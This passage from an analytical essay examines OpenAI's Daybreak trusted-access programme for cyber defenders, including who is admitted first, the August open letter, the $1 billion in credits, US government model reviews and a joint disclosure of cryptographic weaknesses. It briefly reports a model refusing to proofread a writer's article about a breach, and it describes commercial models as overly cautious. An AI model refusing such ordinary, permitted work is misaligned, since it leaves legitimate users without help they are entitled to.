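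OpenAI can answer part of this criticism. It had recommended trusted access for analysing malware since May, so fewer of these requests would probably have been blocked if they had come from an approved account. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to the programme after the breach. But companies often learn they need help on the day of an attack, when they can't wait for an application to be approved. Faster access for responders, perhaps limited to reading logs and explaining exploits, would address Willison's complaint without giving them a model that writes new attacks.

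### Large firms first

Those left out of the early rounds complained about how participants were chosen, as well as about refusals. Bruce Schneier and David Lie had objected in April that private companies were choosing whose systems to defend first. Nearly half of OpenAI's first 17 named participants were large financial firms. By August, Axios was directing readers to an article whose headline called Anthropic and OpenAI "cybersecurity's kingmakers".

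There is a good reason to serve Microsoft early: when it repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects every customer who installs the update, including a clinic that isn't part of TAC. Fixes to Cisco's network equipment or an open-source library also protect everyone who installs them. Giving a bank early access does much less for outsiders, because a bank mostly uses the model to protect its own systems and customers.

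The booking company is a harder case. Its software is too obscure to interest a large security firm, but a break-in would expose referral letters from every clinic that uses it. Probably only the company itself would search the code for flaws, and it may not have an engineer who knows how. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes the same problem at water systems, electricity providers and local governments, which have long lacked the money, staff and time for better defences.

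OpenAI had said in its spring action plan that it wanted neither unrestricted release nor access limited to a small group of chosen organisations. In its later announcements, it tried to set out an approach between the two.

### The August letter

On 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter that Microsoft also signed. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Other signatories included Anthropic, Google and several major banks, according to TechInformed.

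OpenAI's letter assigns work to four groups:

- *Every organisation* should treat cyber defence as an urgent matter for its leaders, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes work.
- *Security companies and technology partners* should test defences continuously against the strongest models and give critical infrastructure operators practical help.
- *Governments* should pay for defence where essential services can't, speed up the growth of trusted access programmes and impose costs on attackers.
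- *AI companies* should provide responsible access to models, significant funding and training, and share their assessments of threats.

The letter contains no deadlines or sums of money, so a company could sign it without changing much. Many signatories also sell what they are asking others to buy. Even so, the NCSC's report of rising attacks three months later partly supports their warning.

It does contain one useful standard, which is that security companies should measure progress by the number of organisations protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. Microsoft and OpenAI could apply those measures to their own exchange. Figures on how many shared customers they had helped, or how quickly they had contained an intrusion, would be far more informative than another statement of support.

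### The $1 billion

A week after the letter, OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The money would go first to US organisations with limited security resources, including water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

The $1 billion is a hundred times the $10 million in credits that OpenAI promised in February. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit for OpenAI's own products, though OpenAI's announcement also counts training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI does not say how much goes to each. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and a water utility can't use them to hire an engineer or replace an old controller.

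OpenAI wanted customers to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. That deadline makes sense if the lead over open-weight models lasts about as long, but many small organisations will struggle to apply, pass the checks and learn the tools in that time. Those that find many flaws shortly before the deadline will still need staff to fix them afterwards.

OpenAI seems to have understood this, because it paired the credits with practical help. It started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves thousands of US public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. A first group would get access to Daybreak, training and help deciding what to fix. After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI had already offered states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, as well as access and technical help. Their teams used the support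 to review code, develop patches and confirm fixes without interrupting the water supply.

By then, more than 35 products and services from OpenAI's partners also used the Daybreak models. These may help the booking company more than a grant would, because it could buy a scan from a firm that knows how to read the results. It would still reach the models only as a customer of a large security company.

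The 2,000 approved organisations already included some from defence and law enforcement, and OpenAI had set up partnerships with several allied governments by June. These public bodies may want to exploit flaws as well as repair them. OpenAI restricts the programme to authorised cyber defence, but a military unit that finds a zero-day in a rival's equipment has a reason not to disclose it, and an outsider could not tell if it had kept one secret.

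### Who decides

OpenAI sets the terms of Daybreak and chooses its members, but by summer the US government was influencing which models OpenAI could offer. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not impose a licensing requirement.

The government then acted more forcefully than a voluntary system would imply. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that expects the government to block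 a release has little freedom to refuse a voluntary review.

These decisions also affect ordinary defenders. Willison attributes much of the caution in commercial models to the threat of export controls, and reports that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, refused to proofread his article about the July breach. He also thinks officials misunderstood what they were restricting, because Fable was more likely than Mythos to refuse to turn a flaw into an exploit. His account of the officials' reasoning is an impression, but a government that can't distinguish how capable a model is from how readily it assists attacks may restrict the safer model.

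Governments have better grounds than OpenAI for some of these choices because they can use secret intelligence about who is planning attacks, and voters can hold them responsible for serving a bank before a hospital. But voters need to know how those choices are made, and *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that the administration would not disclose how its framework worked. OpenAI publishes the rules for its tiers, though some of the criteria are vague.

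A government review also shortens the lead if other defenders have to wait for it. Thirty days is about a seventh of the six-to-seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated. The delay may be worthwhile if the review finds a serious fault in the safeguards, but less so if a finished model sits unused while a rival in another country releases a similar one without review.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). No access tier was designed for such a case. The companies had told the US government first. They withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms, but wrote that the public faced no immediate threat and that newer US standards, designed to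 resist quantum computers, were not affected.

The decision follows the same logic as giving defenders a head start, but with a much smaller group. A researcher who finds an ordinary flaw tells the company that can repair it. One patch can't repair a weak algorithm, because many companies have built it into their products and all of them have to replace it. A company like Microsoft would need to know early and might have to change its software in many places. But each additional company that learns the details makes a leak more likely.

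Telling a government first is reasonable here because it can coordinate the replacement of the affected algorithms across industries. But early disclosure also gives that government's intelligence agencies knowledge they could use against everyone else before the replacement is finished. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery through a US briefing and confirmed that it was valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Countries without such close ties to Washington had to rely on the public statement, which warned of the threat but did not identify the algorithms to replace.
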